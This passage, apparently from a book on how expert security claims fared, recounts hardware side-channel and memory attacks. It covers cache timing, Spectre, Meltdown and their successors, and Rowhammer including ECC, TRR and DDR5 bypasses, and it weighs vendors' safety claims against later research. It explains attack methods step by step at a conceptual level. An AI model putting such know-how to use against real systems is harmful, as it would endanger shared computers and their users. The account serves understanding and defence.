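An attacker who times a server over a network faces delays much larger than the timing differences he is trying to measure. Most of those delays disappear if he can run a program on the same processor as his victim. Many people share processors with strangers without thinking about it, because cloud companies rent out parts of one machine to several customers and a browser runs programs from every web page its user visits.

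In January 2018 researchers published two attacks of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, which together affected billions of devices. The attacks relied on a design that manufacturers had used for over twenty years. This time the experts' mistake was mostly an unstated assumption that when a processor discards a piece of work, no program can find out what the work was.

### Caches and guesses

A processor takes about 200 cycles, or ticks of its clock, to fetch a number from main memory. To save time, it keeps copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, the nearest of which can deliver a number in about five cycles. A program gets the same number either way, but it can time the fetch to work out whether the number was in the cache.

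Even with caches, a processor often has to wait for data from main memory. Programs contain many branches, where the next step depends on a test, such as whether a password is correct. If the test needs data that hasn't arrived, the processor predicts the outcome from the results of earlier tests, saves its state and continues as if the prediction were correct. This is called speculative execution, and it saves time when the prediction is right. Otherwise, the processor discards the extra work and returns to the saved state.

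Gruss (2018), in *Microarchitectural Attacks*, compares speculative execution to a pizzeria that starts cooking before customers have ordered. Suppose three customers in a row ask for chillies, so the cook starts a fourth chilli pizza while the next customer is still reading the menu. She orders mushrooms, and he throws the pizza away. Nobody gets the wrong dish, but the jar of chillies he fetched from the cellar is still on the counter, so anyone who now asks for chillies will get them noticeably faster.

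Processor designers distinguish between the architecture, which is the set of instructions and results guaranteed to programmers in the manual, and the microarchitecture, which is the machinery that produces those results. After a wrong guess, the processor restores everything the architecture covers. The cache is part of the microarchitecture, so data loaded into it during the wrong guess remains there.

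### Early warnings and the hyper-threading dispute

In *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* (1995), Sibert, Porras and Lindell examined Intel's processors for use in secure systems and warned that programs could signal to each other through the timing of the cache. They also objected that people scrutinised hardware protection far less than software, a disparity they found harder to justify as processors became more complex. Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018) mentions an "early 1990s" paper, which may be the same one, about the danger of fetching data into the cache across privilege boundaries.

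In May 2005 Colin Percival, a member of the security team of the FreeBSD operating system, showed that one program could use the cache to spy on another without the other's cooperation. The attack exploited hyper-threading, Intel's name for running two programs at once on a single processor core. On a Pentium 4 the two programs shared an 8-kilobyte cache with 32 compartments. Percival's paper, *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit*, describes a spy program that fills every compartment with its own data and then repeatedly reads it back. Whenever the other program uses a compartment, it pushes out some of the spy's data, and the spy's next read of that compartment takes longer.

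Percival ran this program next to OpenSSL while OpenSSL used a 1,024-bit RSA key. OpenSSL raised a number to a secret power through a series of squarings and multiplications whose order depended on the key. The two operations used different areas of memory, so they left different patterns in the cache. OpenSSL did the calculation in two halves, each with a 512-bit secret exponent, and the order of operations revealed about 200 bits of each exponent. The patterns also gave hints about which stored number OpenSSL was multiplying by, which added about 110 more. That made about 310 bits out of 512, and anyone who knows more than half the bits can easily factor the RSA number and recover the whole key.

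Percival had minimized other activity on the machine, and he noted that an attacker who couldn't do so might need several attempts. eWeek reported that Intel acknowledged the attack on at least one "specifically configured" type of machine and was working with operating system makers on safeguards.

In the 2005 mailing-list thread *Hyper-Threading Vulnerability*, Linux developers disagreed about how much the attack mattered. Before the paper was out, one complained that he could see no evidence of a problem. Daniel Jacobowitz, who had read the paper, called it "definitely a legitimate issue" but thought Percival had exaggerated its severity. Andy Isaacson praised the work but doubted that the attack was practical on a busy machine, where the operating system keeps moving programs around and the spy program can't detect when it is no longer running alongside its victim.

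On 16 May Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that he would be "really surprised" if anyone turned the flaw into a practical attack on "real-world pgp key usage" or anything like it. (PGP encrypts and signs email.) He argued that a faster processor lets the spy check the cache more often but also speeds up the operation the spy is trying to follow. He added that the idea was neither new nor specific to hyper-threading, and that people who wanted to hide operations on keys should be careful.

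Percival answered that most advanced undergraduates in computer science or mathematics could build the attack from his paper within a few weeks. Netcraft quoted him as saying that the attack was a particular concern for web hosting companies, whose customers could steal one another's keys. Slashdot's *Hyper-Threading, Linus Torvalds vs. Colin Percival* includes his angrier reply that Torvalds would not fix problems he did not understand.

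### Flush+Reload

Eight years later, in July 2013, *Flush+Reload* (Yarom and Falkner, 2013) reported an attack through the processor's cache on a key in GnuPG, a widely used free program that does the same job as PGP. To save memory, operating systems often keep a single copy of a program's code for everyone who runs it. The attacker uses a processor instruction to flush a piece of that shared code from all the caches, waits briefly, and then times how long it takes to read the code again. A quick read means the victim has just used that code.

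GnuPG also squared for every bit of the key but multiplied only when the bit was 1, so the order of these operations revealed the key. The spy watched the code for squaring, multiplying and taking remainders, checking each about once every 2,500 cycles.

Yarom and Falkner recovered an average of 98.7 percent of the secret bits from one signature when both programs ran under one operating system, and 96.7 percent when they ran in separate virtual machines, the kind that cloud customers rent. They combined pairs of recordings and concluded that two signatures were enough to recover the whole key, whereas an attacker timing a server over a network may need millions of readings to average out the noise.

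Torvalds had doubted that anyone would turn the leak into a real-world attack, and Flush+Reload wasn't quite one. He had not denied that the leak existed or that Percival could use it in a laboratory. Yarom and Falkner tested their attack on otherwise idle machines and expected other activity to make the recordings worse. If several copies of GnuPG ran at once, the spy program could not tell them apart and recovered nothing. The attack also used a different cache and didn't need hyper-threading, which supports Torvalds's remark that the problem was not specific to hyper-threading. Valdis Kletnieks of Virginia Tech commented at the time that the attack was not "a knockout blow" by itself, because the spy program had to share memory with GnuPG.

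So Torvalds's prediction holds as he worded it, but his reasoning looks much weaker. If faster processors help the spy and the victim equally, that shows at most that spying gets no easier over time. It doesn't show that spying was hard to begin with, and Percival had already done it. Yarom and Falkner called their attack "a real, immediate threat", GnuPG's developers changed the program, and CERT/CC's *L3 CPU shared cache architecture is susceptible to a Flush+Reload side-channel attack* (2013) treated the leak as a vulnerability. An administrator who dismissed the whole subject in 2005 because of Torvalds's message would have read more into it than he wrote.

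### Spectre and Meltdown, step by step

Percival's spy process and Flush+Reload revealed only which memory a program actually used. Speculative execution lets an attacker make the processor use memory that the program would never access. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes several versions of this attack. Kocher had also introduced timing attacks in 1995.

Suppose a program keeps a list of 16 public entries, with a secret stored elsewhere in its memory. Anyone may ask for an entry by its position, and the program first checks that the position is within the list. The simplest version of Spectre then works like this:

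1. The attacker asks for valid positions several times, so the processor comes to expect the check to pass. Then he asks for a position far beyond the end of the list, where the first letter of the secret is stored. The length of the list is not in the cache, and while the processor waits for it, it wrongly guesses that the check will pass.
2. The processor reads the secret letter, say a T, which computers store as the number 84. The program's next instruction uses that number to choose an entry in a second table, so the processor fetches entry 84.
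3. The length of the list arrives. The processor discovers its mistake and discards both results, but entry 84 is still in the cache.
4. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the table's 256 entries. Entry 84 arrives quickly, so the letter is T.

The program checks the position correctly and would be safe on a processor that always waited for the result of the check, so it has no bug in the ordinary sense. The attacker must find a victim program with instructions of the right form, and Kocher and colleagues found usable ones in a standard part of Windows.

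Their demonstration read about 10 kilobytes a second on an ordinary tablet computer. The secret it read was "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage", the message that had been encrypted with RSA-129. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that could read the private memory of the browser process running it. Google had made the clock in its Chrome browser less precise to discourage timing attacks, so they made their own clock from a second program that only counted.

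Meltdown is simpler than Spectre and doesn't need a suitable victim program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can access all of a computer's memory. For speed, the main operating systems included the kernel's memory among the addresses of every ordinary program but marked it as off limits. A program that tried to read it got an error. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) found in *Meltdown* that many Intel processors fetched the forbidden data anyway and let the next few instructions use it before the error took effect. Those instructions could leave a trace in the cache, as in Spectre.

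Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes a second, with about one byte in 5,000 wrong. At that speed, copying eight gigabytes would take four to five hours. The attack also worked between containers, which are a cheap way to separate customers who share one kernel.

### A negative result

Anders Fogh, a security researcher, had nearly found Meltdown the previous summer. In *Negative Result*, published on 28 July, Fogh (2017) begins by supposing that most researchers would immediately think an ordinary program "cannot" read kernel memory because of page tables, the lists the processor checks to see who may use which memory. He thought this answer too simple, because the processor might use a value the program was forbidden to read before it acted on the error caused by reading it.

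His idea needed four things to be true:

- the processor carries on speculatively after a forbidden read
- the extra instructions run before the error stops them
- those instructions can load data into the cache
- the processor gives them the forbidden number

He couldn't test the first three separately, so he tested them together on a laptop processor. His program attempted a forbidden read and, in the next instruction, fetched a piece of ordinary data. Reading that data afterwards took about 71 cycles, compared with about 286 when he removed the second instruction. This showed that the second instruction had run and left a trace, even though the processor discarded it.

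The fourth condition seemed to fail. Fogh put 4,096 at the forbidden address, which should have made the processor fetch data from somewhere else, but the processor acted as if the number were zero. He concluded that Intel's processors probably did not pass on the real value.

Lipp and colleagues also got zeros. They found that the extra instructions sometimes received the real number before the zero replaced it, so their program tried again whenever it got a zero. Their attack worked on several processors, including a server model of the same generation as the one in Fogh's laptop.

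Fogh was wrong about Intel's processors in general, but his account was much better than Apache's confident bulletin of 2002 because he gave the processor, the code and the number of runs, and separated what he had confirmed from what had failed. He also wrote that he felt he had opened a "Pandora's box", because the results showed that discarded work was visible and that it continued past the barrier around the kernel. The title alone would have reassured a reader, but the full text showed that three of the four conditions held and that the fourth had been tested in only one way.

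### Four reports in a few months

By the time Fogh published, Jann Horn, a 22-year-old researcher at Google's Project Zero, had already succeeded. Horn found both flaws in April 2017 and told Intel and other chip companies on 1 June, according to the Daily Herald. Paul Kocher found Spectre independently. Werner Haas and Thomas Prescher of the German company Cyberus were among those who independently discovered Meltdown, according to Fortune (2018).

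Daniel Gruss, Moritz Lipp and Michael Schwarz of Graz University of Technology found Meltdown after noticing that large technology companies were hurrying to put KAISER, a defence the three had published, into Linux. KAISER removed nearly all of the kernel's memory from the addresses of ordinary programs to stop attackers from working out where the kernel was. Schwarz told the Taipei Times (2018) that the developers had not explained some of the changes, and the team suspected the developers were hiding something much worse. When the three reported Meltdown, Intel replied that they were the fourth to report this class of attack within months. Gruber (2018) quotes Kocher in *Wired* as calling this "a crazy coincidence."

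Fogh doubted that the bug collision was a coincidence. In cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), he compared processor research to mapping unknown country. Researchers start from the same published map, so they see the same frontier and tend to take the same paths into it. He traced the groundwork to the cache research of around 2005 and named Percival's paper as his favourite.

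In *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, Schneier (2018) says he was surprised that it took 20 years for anyone to notice that designers were building insecure hardware, though not that they were building it. He attributes the delay to designers lacking the expertise to find such flaws, while the people who had it were busy with ordinary software bugs. Sibert and colleagues had made much the same complaint in 1995. If so, very few people were looking for these flaws, and 20 years without attacks was weak evidence that the design was safe, as were the eleven years without an attack on SIKE. Once several teams had the tools and looked in the right place, they found the flaw within months.

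### Did anyone say it was impossible?

Kocher and colleagues write that people had "previously assumed" that a processor's wrong guesses had no security implications, but they don't quote or cite anyone who said so. Fogh was guessing what most researchers would think, and he disagreed with that view. Neither statement is a dated denial by a qualified speaker, so neither passes the first test for an impossibility claim.

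The closest thing to an official statement is a phrase in Intel's 2016 programming manual, quoted by Kocher and colleagues. It describes certain instructions as limiting speculative execution "because the results of speculatively executed instructions are discarded." The results were indeed discarded, but the manual did not guarantee that the cache would be unaffected. When the attacks became public, Intel said that the affected computers were "operating as designed", which was also true. Kocher and colleagues therefore wanted manuals to specify what a processor may reveal about its work as well as what results it must produce.

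Although the assumption can't be traced to a particular person or date, there is good evidence that people relied on it. They made design decisions, with known dates and authors, that made no sense without it. Operating systems mapped the kernel's memory into every program's address space and protected it only with a permission bit. Cryptographic programmers who removed timing differences considered only the instructions that their programs officially executed. Browser makers ran untrusted code in the same process as private data.

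Even researchers who saw the relevant evidence could miss its significance. In 2013, Yarom and Falkner recorded GnuPG and saw code for squaring enter the cache before the processor knew whether it would need it. They correctly identified speculative execution as the cause. But they were looking for something else, so they treated the traces of discarded work as noise and moved their measurements to parts of the code where speculation interfered less. They even expected it to help protect the repaired GnuPG slightly, because the processor would probably load one remaining suspicious piece of code whatever the key was. Yarom later co-wrote both the Spectre and the Meltdown papers.

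Because this assumption was tacit, researchers had no written claim to challenge like those the TLS standards contained. No one knows how firmly experts held it. If processor designers had been asked in 2010 whether discarded instructions could reveal a password, some might have said no with 99 percent confidence and others might have seen the problem immediately.

Failure rates have to leave such cases out, because nobody can count the unstated assumptions that held. A tally of stated claims therefore omits Spectre and Meltdown, which forced changes to more computers than the failure of any stated claim about timing or caches. Even experts who were perfectly calibrated about every claim they made could still be surprised by attacks that exploit assumptions they had not thought to state.

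### What manufacturers said afterwards

On 3 January 2018 the chip maker AMD said that its processors had "near zero risk" from the version of Spectre that misdirects a jump to another part of a program, and that they were not vulnerable to Meltdown. Eight days later it accepted that this version of Spectre did apply to its processors, though it still thought an attack would be difficult. The "near zero" estimate failed in practice in July 2022, when researchers at ETH Zurich published Retbleed, a related attack that read kernel memory on several generations of AMD processors as well as Intel ones.

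AMD's claim about Meltdown has held up better. In November 2018 a large team, including several of the original discoverers, worked systematically through the possible variants. They found that AMD processors were susceptible to some effects of the same general kind, but not to the original attack, which reads kernel memory. The team demonstrated seven new attacks on various processors and, according to Schneier's summary, tried six other Meltdown variants without success.

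In January 2018, Schneier predicted worse flaws that would let attackers change or delete data as well as read it, and that would leave people no choice but to throw their devices away. He gave no deadline, so the prediction can't be proved wrong. So far people have not had to throw their devices away, because manufacturers have been able to patch or work around most of the flaws, with some loss of speed.

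### Repairs up to 2026

KAISER blocked Meltdown almost completely, although its inventors had designed it for something else. Linux, Windows and macOS adopted versions of it around the time Meltdown was announced. Intel later corrected the flaw in new processors, and that repair has held up well.

Spectre has been much harder to deal with, because guessing makes processors fast. Programmers can insert instructions that make the processor wait, but putting one after every test would slow programs severely. Hiding the changes to the cache isn't enough, since discarded work can also affect how busy other parts of the processor are. Kocher and colleagues warned that any fix to software or to a processor's internal code would be a stopgap.

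The warning applies to hyper-threading too. In 2018 VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam, spied on a neighbouring program through the processor's store of recent address lookups, without using the data cache. Dividing the cache between programs, one of the defences Percival had suggested, does not stop this attack. OpenBSD turned hyper-threading off by default that June, as FreeBSD and Ubuntu had done for a time in 2005.

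Researchers were still getting around the fixes in 2025. That May, ETH Zurich announced Branch Privilege Injection, an attack on the barrier that newer Intel processors keep between guesses made for ordinary programs and those made for the kernel. The processor updated its records of past jumps slightly late, so it could label a guess learned from an attacker's program as the kernel's. The researchers read memory at about 5.6 kilobytes a second on a fully updated Linux computer. The same month, VUSec showed with Training Solo that an attacker could sometimes use the kernel's own code to mistrain the guesses made for the kernel. In those cases, separating the two sets of guesses gave no protection. Intel issued updates for both attacks.

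VMScape followed in September 2025. It let the user of a rented virtual machine read secrets from the cloud company's program that ran the machine, on AMD processors and some older Intel ones. On one AMD model it read only 32 bytes a second, but encryption keys are often 32 bytes or shorter. Linux developers responded by clearing the processor's stored branch predictions before it switched from the virtual machine to that program.

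In January 2026 researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, described StackWarp, an attack that exploits a different shortcut in AMD processors. AMD sells a feature meant to protect a customer's virtual machine even from the company that hosts it. By running code on the neighbouring hyper-thread, a dishonest host could change where the protected machine looked for its working data. The researchers used this to steal keys and get past password checks. This time the attacker could alter data, as Schneier had feared, but only with control of the host machine. AMD had already released fixes for its server processors.

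Nobody appears to have publicly documented an attack on a real victim that used Spectre, Meltdown or one of their successors. The closest case was in 2021, when the researcher Julien Voisin found a working Spectre exploit that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for viruses. The exploit could read the file where Linux keeps scrambled passwords. It apparently came from a commercial kit for security testers sold by Immunity, whose founder had crashed Apache in 2002.

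This record is weaker evidence than it would be for an email worm, because an attack that only reads memory leaves little in ordinary logs and victims might never know about it. But an attacker must first get a program running on the victim's processor, and someone who has done that can often find an easier software bug to use next. Cloud companies, which had the most to lose, also began installing fixes before most criminals had heard of the problem. Torvalds's doubt that attackers would bother with this in "real life" has therefore held up better than the separate assumption that processors keep no trace of discarded work.

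## Rowhammer, 2014 to 2026

Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips, changes data that the attacker has no permission to touch, whereas Spectre and Meltdown let an attacker read secrets without changing them. It needs only a program that reads its own memory very quickly. Manufacturers knew of the underlying fault by 2012 and treated it as a cause of crashes. After researchers used Rowhammer to take over a computer in 2015, suppliers repeatedly said that various protections had dealt with it, and researchers tested those protections.

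### How reading one row changes the next

A computer's main memory consists of DRAM chips, which store each bit in a cell with a switch and a tiny capacitor that holds electric charge. A full capacitor stands for one value and an empty one for the other. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes every cell, usually every 64 milliseconds, by reading its value and writing it back.

The cells form rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. It does this by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along the row, which connects the row's cells to a buffer. When a program needs a different row, the chip lowers the voltage again before opening the other one. Each voltage change slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes some of their cells leak charge faster. If a program opens and closes the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell next to it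 can lose enough charge to flip its bit. The problem grew as manufacturers made cells smaller and packed them closer together.

In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Kim, Daly and colleagues tested 129 memory modules, the small boards that hold the chips, from three major manufacturers. They caused errors in 110 of them (85 percent), including every module made in 2012 or 2013. Opening one row 139,000 times was enough to cause an error in the most fragile module. A row can open about once every 50 nanoseconds, so this takes about seven milliseconds, or about a ninth of the time between refreshes.

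They also wrote an ordinary program that flipped bits on Intel and AMD computers. It read from two rows in turn, flushing the data from the processor's cache after each read so that the next one had to go to the memory chip. On one Intel processor, it flipped nearly 23,000 bits in two tests of a two-gigabyte module. A second program that read from only one row flipped none, because the row stayed open. The flips therefore came from opening and closing rows, not from the reading itself.

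### "Only a reliability issue"

Chip makers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that memory cells can disturb one another, and they tested chips for this before selling them. Cisco (2015), a maker of network equipment and servers, wrote that the industry first encountered Rowhammer on a large scale in 2012, when demanding computing jobs corrupted memory and crashed machines. Intel applied for several patents on countermeasures that year.

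Kim and colleagues warned that "with some engineering effort" they could probably turn their program into an attack that crashed a computer or even took control of it, but left that to others. In *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Seaborn and Flake (2015) said the warning had little effect and most people still classed Rowhammer as "only a reliability issue". (Thomas Dullien, who wrote about weird machines, gives talks as Halvar Flake.) Seaborn and Flake thought this was because the flips looked random. An attacker can't decide which cells are weak, and a random change to memory will usually either do nothing useful or crash something.

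Seaborn and Flake recalled this view but named nobody who held it, so it can't be scored as an expert's claim. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) wrote on Project Zero's blog that many exploit writers already knew bit flips could be useful, and cited a 2003 paper by Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel on using random memory errors to escape the restrictions on Java programs. Exploit writers and chip engineers had little reason to talk to each other, and the engineers discussed Rowhammer mostly in patents and standards documents. Seaborn and Dullien suspected that someone would have recognised the danger earlier if manufacturers had discussed it more openly.

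### Taking control with one flipped bit

An attacker cannot predict which cells will flip the first time, but a cell that has flipped once tends to flip again, in the same direction, when he hammers the same rows. He can therefore search his own memory, where a flip harms nobody, until he finds one of the rare weak cells in a useful position. He then gives that piece of memory back and arranges for the operating system to store something valuable there.

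Seaborn and Dullien attacked page tables, which record the memory each program may use. Each entry is a 64-bit number that includes the number of one page, or block, of memory. On a computer with eight gigabytes of memory, the page number takes up 21 of those bits, so roughly a third of possible bit flips would make an entry point to another real page. Their program first got Linux to fill most of the memory with the program's own page tables. An altered entry then probably pointed to one of these tables, which let the program edit its own permissions. After that, it could read and change everything in memory, including the kernel.

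A second program escaped from Native Client, which Google had built to run untrusted code safely in the Chrome browser. Native Client inspected code before running it, and its safety depended on the code not changing afterwards. The program loaded 250 megabytes of harmless, approved instructions and hammered the memory holding them until a bit flip made one dangerous. About 13 percent of the possible flips were usable, and the program could read its own code to check whether one of these had occurred. Google blocked this attack by banning the flush instruction in Native Client. Operating systems couldn't ban it for ordinary programs because processors had no way to turn it off.

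Seaborn and Dullien saw flips on 15 of the 29 laptops they tried. They pointed out that the sample was not representative and that a laptop without flips might still be vulnerable. Before a firmware update, for example, one laptop produced a flip in less than five minutes. After the update, it went so long without a flip that they thought the manufacturer had fixed the fault. Some bits then flipped after almost 40 minutes, which a half-hour test would have missed. They guessed that the update made the computer refresh its memory more often.

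### Error-correcting memory

Most high-end servers have error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which typically stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data. On 30 March 2015, three weeks after the Google work appeared, Cisco announced that Rowhammer was "not exploitable on devices that are equipped with ECC" memory, provided that the checking was turned on. It had tested its own servers with memory it had approved. Cisco also said that the Google researchers had been unable to exploit machines with ECC, but they had reported only that they saw no bit flips on some desktop computers and thought ECC might be hiding them.

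In *Mitigations Available for the DRAM Row Hammer Vulnerability*, a post on Cisco's blog, Fridley and Santos wrote that protections developed by Cisco's three main memory suppliers "fully resolve or mitigate" the problem. The words "or mitigate" make the statement almost impossible to refute. In the comments, Seaborn asked for a source for their separate statement about defences in Intel's server processors. Santos answered that suppliers could get the information from Intel, which did not help anyone outside the industry. Synopsys, which designs memory controllers, was more careful, writing in *Row Hammering* that ECC would make an attack "much harder."

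The usual kind of ECC memory corrects one flipped bit in a 64-bit word and detects two, in which case the computer should stop. An attacker needs three flips in the right places to turn one valid word into another that passes the check. The case for ECC as a defense was that the attacker would surely cause two flips first and crash the machine. VUSec's *ECCploit* (2018) reports that at every talk the group gave on Rowhammer, someone in the audience would ask, "But surely, ECC memory will stop this?"

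The argument depended on the attacker having to find all three flips at once. He can find them one at a time, because a weak cell flips only if the cells directly above and below it hold the opposite value. If he makes the neighbouring rows identical to the row between them except in one position, at most one bit can flip in each word, and ECC corrects it. The correction can take up to a thousand times as long as a normal read on some machines, so the attacker can detect it by timing the read. Once he has found three suitable cells in the same word, he changes the neighbouring rows so that all three flip together.

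For *Exploiting Correcting Codes*, Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues spent a year working out the undocumented ECC methods of four server systems. To do this, they froze memory chips to move them between computers and stuck syringe needles into memory sockets to cause errors. They then attacked one of the four systems, which had an Intel processor, and found 265 combinations of bit flips that ECC missed.

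| Condition | Time to find all 265 | Time to the first one usable on page tables |
|---|---|---|
| No ECC | At most 1 minute | Under 2 seconds |
| ECC, with errors visible to the attacker | 4 hours | 19 minutes |
| ECC, timing single words | 6 days | 12 hours |
| ECC, timing whole rows | 8 weeks | 4 days |

Once the program had found a usable combination, about 40 percent of its attempts gave it access to a forbidden page, but only 2.5 percent gave it access to a page table, which it needed for full control. The other attempts failed without crashing anything, so it could try again. The 19-minute figure applies to a server that, unusually, kept running after errors it couldn't repair. On a properly configured server, the attacker would need the slower methods.

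ECC therefore does slow an attacker down a great deal, as Synopsys expected, but the belief that it would stop one lasted just over three and a half years after Cisco's announcement. Read strictly, Cisco's statement covered only its own servers and the attack published that month. Cojocar and colleagues refuted the reason for trusting ECC, but they did not test a Cisco server, so they did not disprove that narrow claim.

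Their attacks worked on DDR3, a generation of memory that manufacturers were already replacing. In 2025 *ECC.fail* described the first complete attack on Intel servers with DDR4 memory and ECC. On these servers, two well-placed bit flips were often enough, because the ECC changed the word to a wrong value instead of correcting it.

### DDR4 and the word "unlimited"

With DDR4, manufacturers built a protection called target row refresh (TRR) into the memory chips. It detects rows that are opened suspiciously often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. *TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) reports that the leading manufacturers advertised the latest DDR4 memory as "RowHammer-free." VUSec, the group most of these researchers belonged to, said that TRR "was sold as the ultimate solution against Rowhammer."

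These advertisements came from the industry as a group, but the modules themselves contain a more exact claim. Each has an extra chip with a field for the number of times that a row can safely open before its neighbours need refreshing. The manufacturer can enter a number, "untested" or "unlimited". Most of the 42 DDR4 modules that Frigo and colleagues examined were marked "unlimited", regardless of manufacturer. That entry is an expert claim that Rowhammer is impossible on a particular product. Frigo and colleagues changed the field on an older module in an Intel server and found that the server refreshed its memory twice as often when the field was set to "untested" as when it was set to "unlimited". A wrong "unlimited" entry could therefore deprive the owner of a second protection.

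Every known way of hammering failed on all 42 modules, so TRR stopped the attacks its designers knew about. Manufacturers had kept TRR's workings secret, so Frigo and colleagues reconstructed them by sending precisely timed commands to the chips. They found that some versions could track only a few rows. An attacker who hammered more rows than that, up to 19 at once, could keep some of them from being tracked.

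They then wrote a program that tried such patterns automatically, without knowing how a particular chip worked. It flipped bits in 13 of the 42 modules and in 5 of 13 mobile phones. The 13 modules included some from each of the three manufacturers that together made over 95 percent of the world's DRAM. The program's failure to flip bits in the other 29 modules did not prove that they were safe. In 2021 an attack called Blacksmith got past TRR with more irregular patterns.

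Frigo and colleagues also tested the chips with TRR disabled. Bits in some chips then flipped after only 45,000 row openings, a third of the number the worst modules had needed in 2014. Shrinking cells had made new memory more fragile than old memory, and its safety depended on TRR, which buyers could not inspect.

### DDR5 and graphics memory

Manufacturers improved the hidden protection in DDR5 and again didn't explain it. Kaspersky's *Phoenix* reports that this secrecy "led many to believe that DDR5 had effectively solved the Rowhammer problem." No manufacturer appears to have publicly promised this, so the belief can't be traced to a particular person or date. The same is true of the belief about discarded work in processors.

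In *Phoenix* (2026), Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues worked out how the new protection behaved, using test boards that Google had helped to develop. It had far fewer blind spots than the DDR4 version, and they were spread over many refreshes. An attack had to stay synchronized with thousands of refresh commands, and missing even one would make it fail. The Phoenix attack detected missed refreshes and adjusted its timing. The researchers announced it in September 2025. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying that they flipped bits in all 15 modules they tested and took full control of a PC with default settings in as little as 109 seconds.

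The flips allowed different attacks on different modules. Notebookcheck reports that 73 percent of the modules (11 of the 15) were open to an attack on the RSA keys that protect remote logins, but only 33 percent to one that altered the program Linux uses to grant administrator rights. All 15 modules came from SK Hynix. The belief that DDR5 was safe is clearly false for that company's memory, but Phoenix provides no evidence about the other two large manufacturers.

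Researchers extended the attack to graphics cards, which have their own memory chips. *MORDOR* (2026) cites GPUHammer, which in 2025 flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia card. A single flip could ruin the accuracy of an image-recognition model stored there. *HammerSim* (2026) cites a successor, GDDRHammer, whose inventors described attacks that start on a graphics processor and reach other components. These attacks did not refute any documented promise about graphics memory.

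### Protections with a mathematical argument

TRR failed repeatedly because its designers had tested it only against the attacks they knew. *SoK* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2025), written by a different team from the 2014 paper's, reviews 48 hardware defences and sorts them by the kind of guarantee they offer. Some come with a proof that no pattern of accesses can flip a bit, and others with a proof that a successful attack is extremely improbable. A third group has only survived testing, and attackers have often broken defences of this kind.

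The 2014 team proposed PARA, the simplest defence with a proof, in the same paper that exposed the fault. Whenever a row opens, PARA has a small fixed chance of refreshing the neighbouring rows. It keeps no list of suspicious rows that an attacker could overload.

Suppose a bit flips after the rows on both sides of it have each opened 3,000 times, and PARA acts on one opening in 150. The attacker succeeds only if PARA acts on none of 6,000 openings in a row. The probability of this is (149/150)⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 270 quadrillion. Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, use this setting to limit failures to one in 10,000 years for each bank, a section of a memory chip. A computer has many banks, so they expect one failure in about 13 years if all of them are under constant attack.

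This guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot predict the random choices and that the chips withstand 3,000 openings. If they withstood only 1,000, the probability would rise to about one in 650,000, and a fast attacker could expect to succeed within about a minute. The number of openings needed to flip a bit fell from about 140,000 in 2014 to 4,800 in 2020, though the two figures come from different hammering methods. Since then, tests of DDR5 have found values between 5,000 and 12,000, and the industry does not expect the number to fall below a few thousand. Taneja and Qureshi also exclude RowPress, a related attack that holds a row open for a long time, because a memory controller can prevent it by closing rows promptly.

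Even a defence built from proven parts can fail. Microsoft installed one such defence, Sigries, in its Azure Cobalt 200 server processor. Sigries normally counts how often the busiest rows open, but if a program accesses too many rows for it to count, it switches to PARA for several minutes. Microsoft's engineers knew that the switch to PARA left a brief gap, and they limited the danger to one hour a year for each small section of memory. They described the switch back to counting as always safe.

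Taneja and Qureshi found that the switch back was unsafe too, because the counters restart at zero even though a row may already have opened hundreds of times since its neighbours were last refreshed. In their model, which has 32 banks of eight sections, an hour a year for each section adds up to as many as 256 vulnerable hours a year, and an attacker can move from one section to the next. They calculated that an attacker could cause a failure in about one second.

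Taneja and Qureshi reached this result through analysis, and nobody has yet demonstrated it on a Cobalt 200. They had to estimate the exact settings because Microsoft had not published them. But "always safe" was a claim about the design, and they showed that it did not follow from the reasons given. They could do so because Microsoft had described Sigries in a research paper, whereas Frigo and colleagues had needed special equipment to learn as much about TRR. Taneja and Qureshi propose a replacement, FiRM, in which the designer chooses the settings for both modes together so that the proof also covers switches between them.

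The industry's long-term answer is to count the openings of every row, so that the tracker misses none. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes the standard for this, PRAC, as "a reliable way to address Rowhammer." Existing DDR5 systems lacked PRAC when Google wrote this, and Taneja and Qureshi estimate that it slows a computer by about 8 percent even when nobody is attacking. Google helped write the standard, so it is well informed but hardly neutral. No attack has refuted Google's claim so far, but researchers have had little hardware with PRAC to attack.

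### Many papers and no known victim

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented Rowhammer attack on a real victim, so sceptics can fairly ask whether it was ever more than a research topic. Cisco knew of no malicious use in March 2015, and Google, which has reason to stress the danger, mentions only attacks by researchers.

That is good evidence that Rowhammer is a poor tool for ordinary criminals. Like Spectre, it requires the attacker to run a program on the victim's computer first, and an attack that works on one model of memory may fail on the next. Google agrees that existing protections make attacks harder, because the attacker must understand the specific memory system in detail. As far as anyone knows, an expert who predicted in 2015 that thieves would ignore Rowhammer for ten years would have been right.

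The lack of reported attacks is much weaker evidence that nobody has ever used Rowhammer. A flipped bit leaves no suspicious file behind, and a computer without ECC doesn't record the flip. With ECC, the log may show repaired errors, but ageing chips and cosmic rays cause those too, and one of the servers that Cojocar and colleagues tested recorded errors only after a certain number had occurred. If victims noticed and reported one Rowhammer attack in 20, the chance of hearing about none of 100 attacks would be only 0.6 percent, so we can be fairly sure that the attack isn't common. But the chance of hearing about none of ten attacks would be 60 percent, so the lack of reports can't rule out occasional use by a skilled and patient attacker, such as an intelligence agency.

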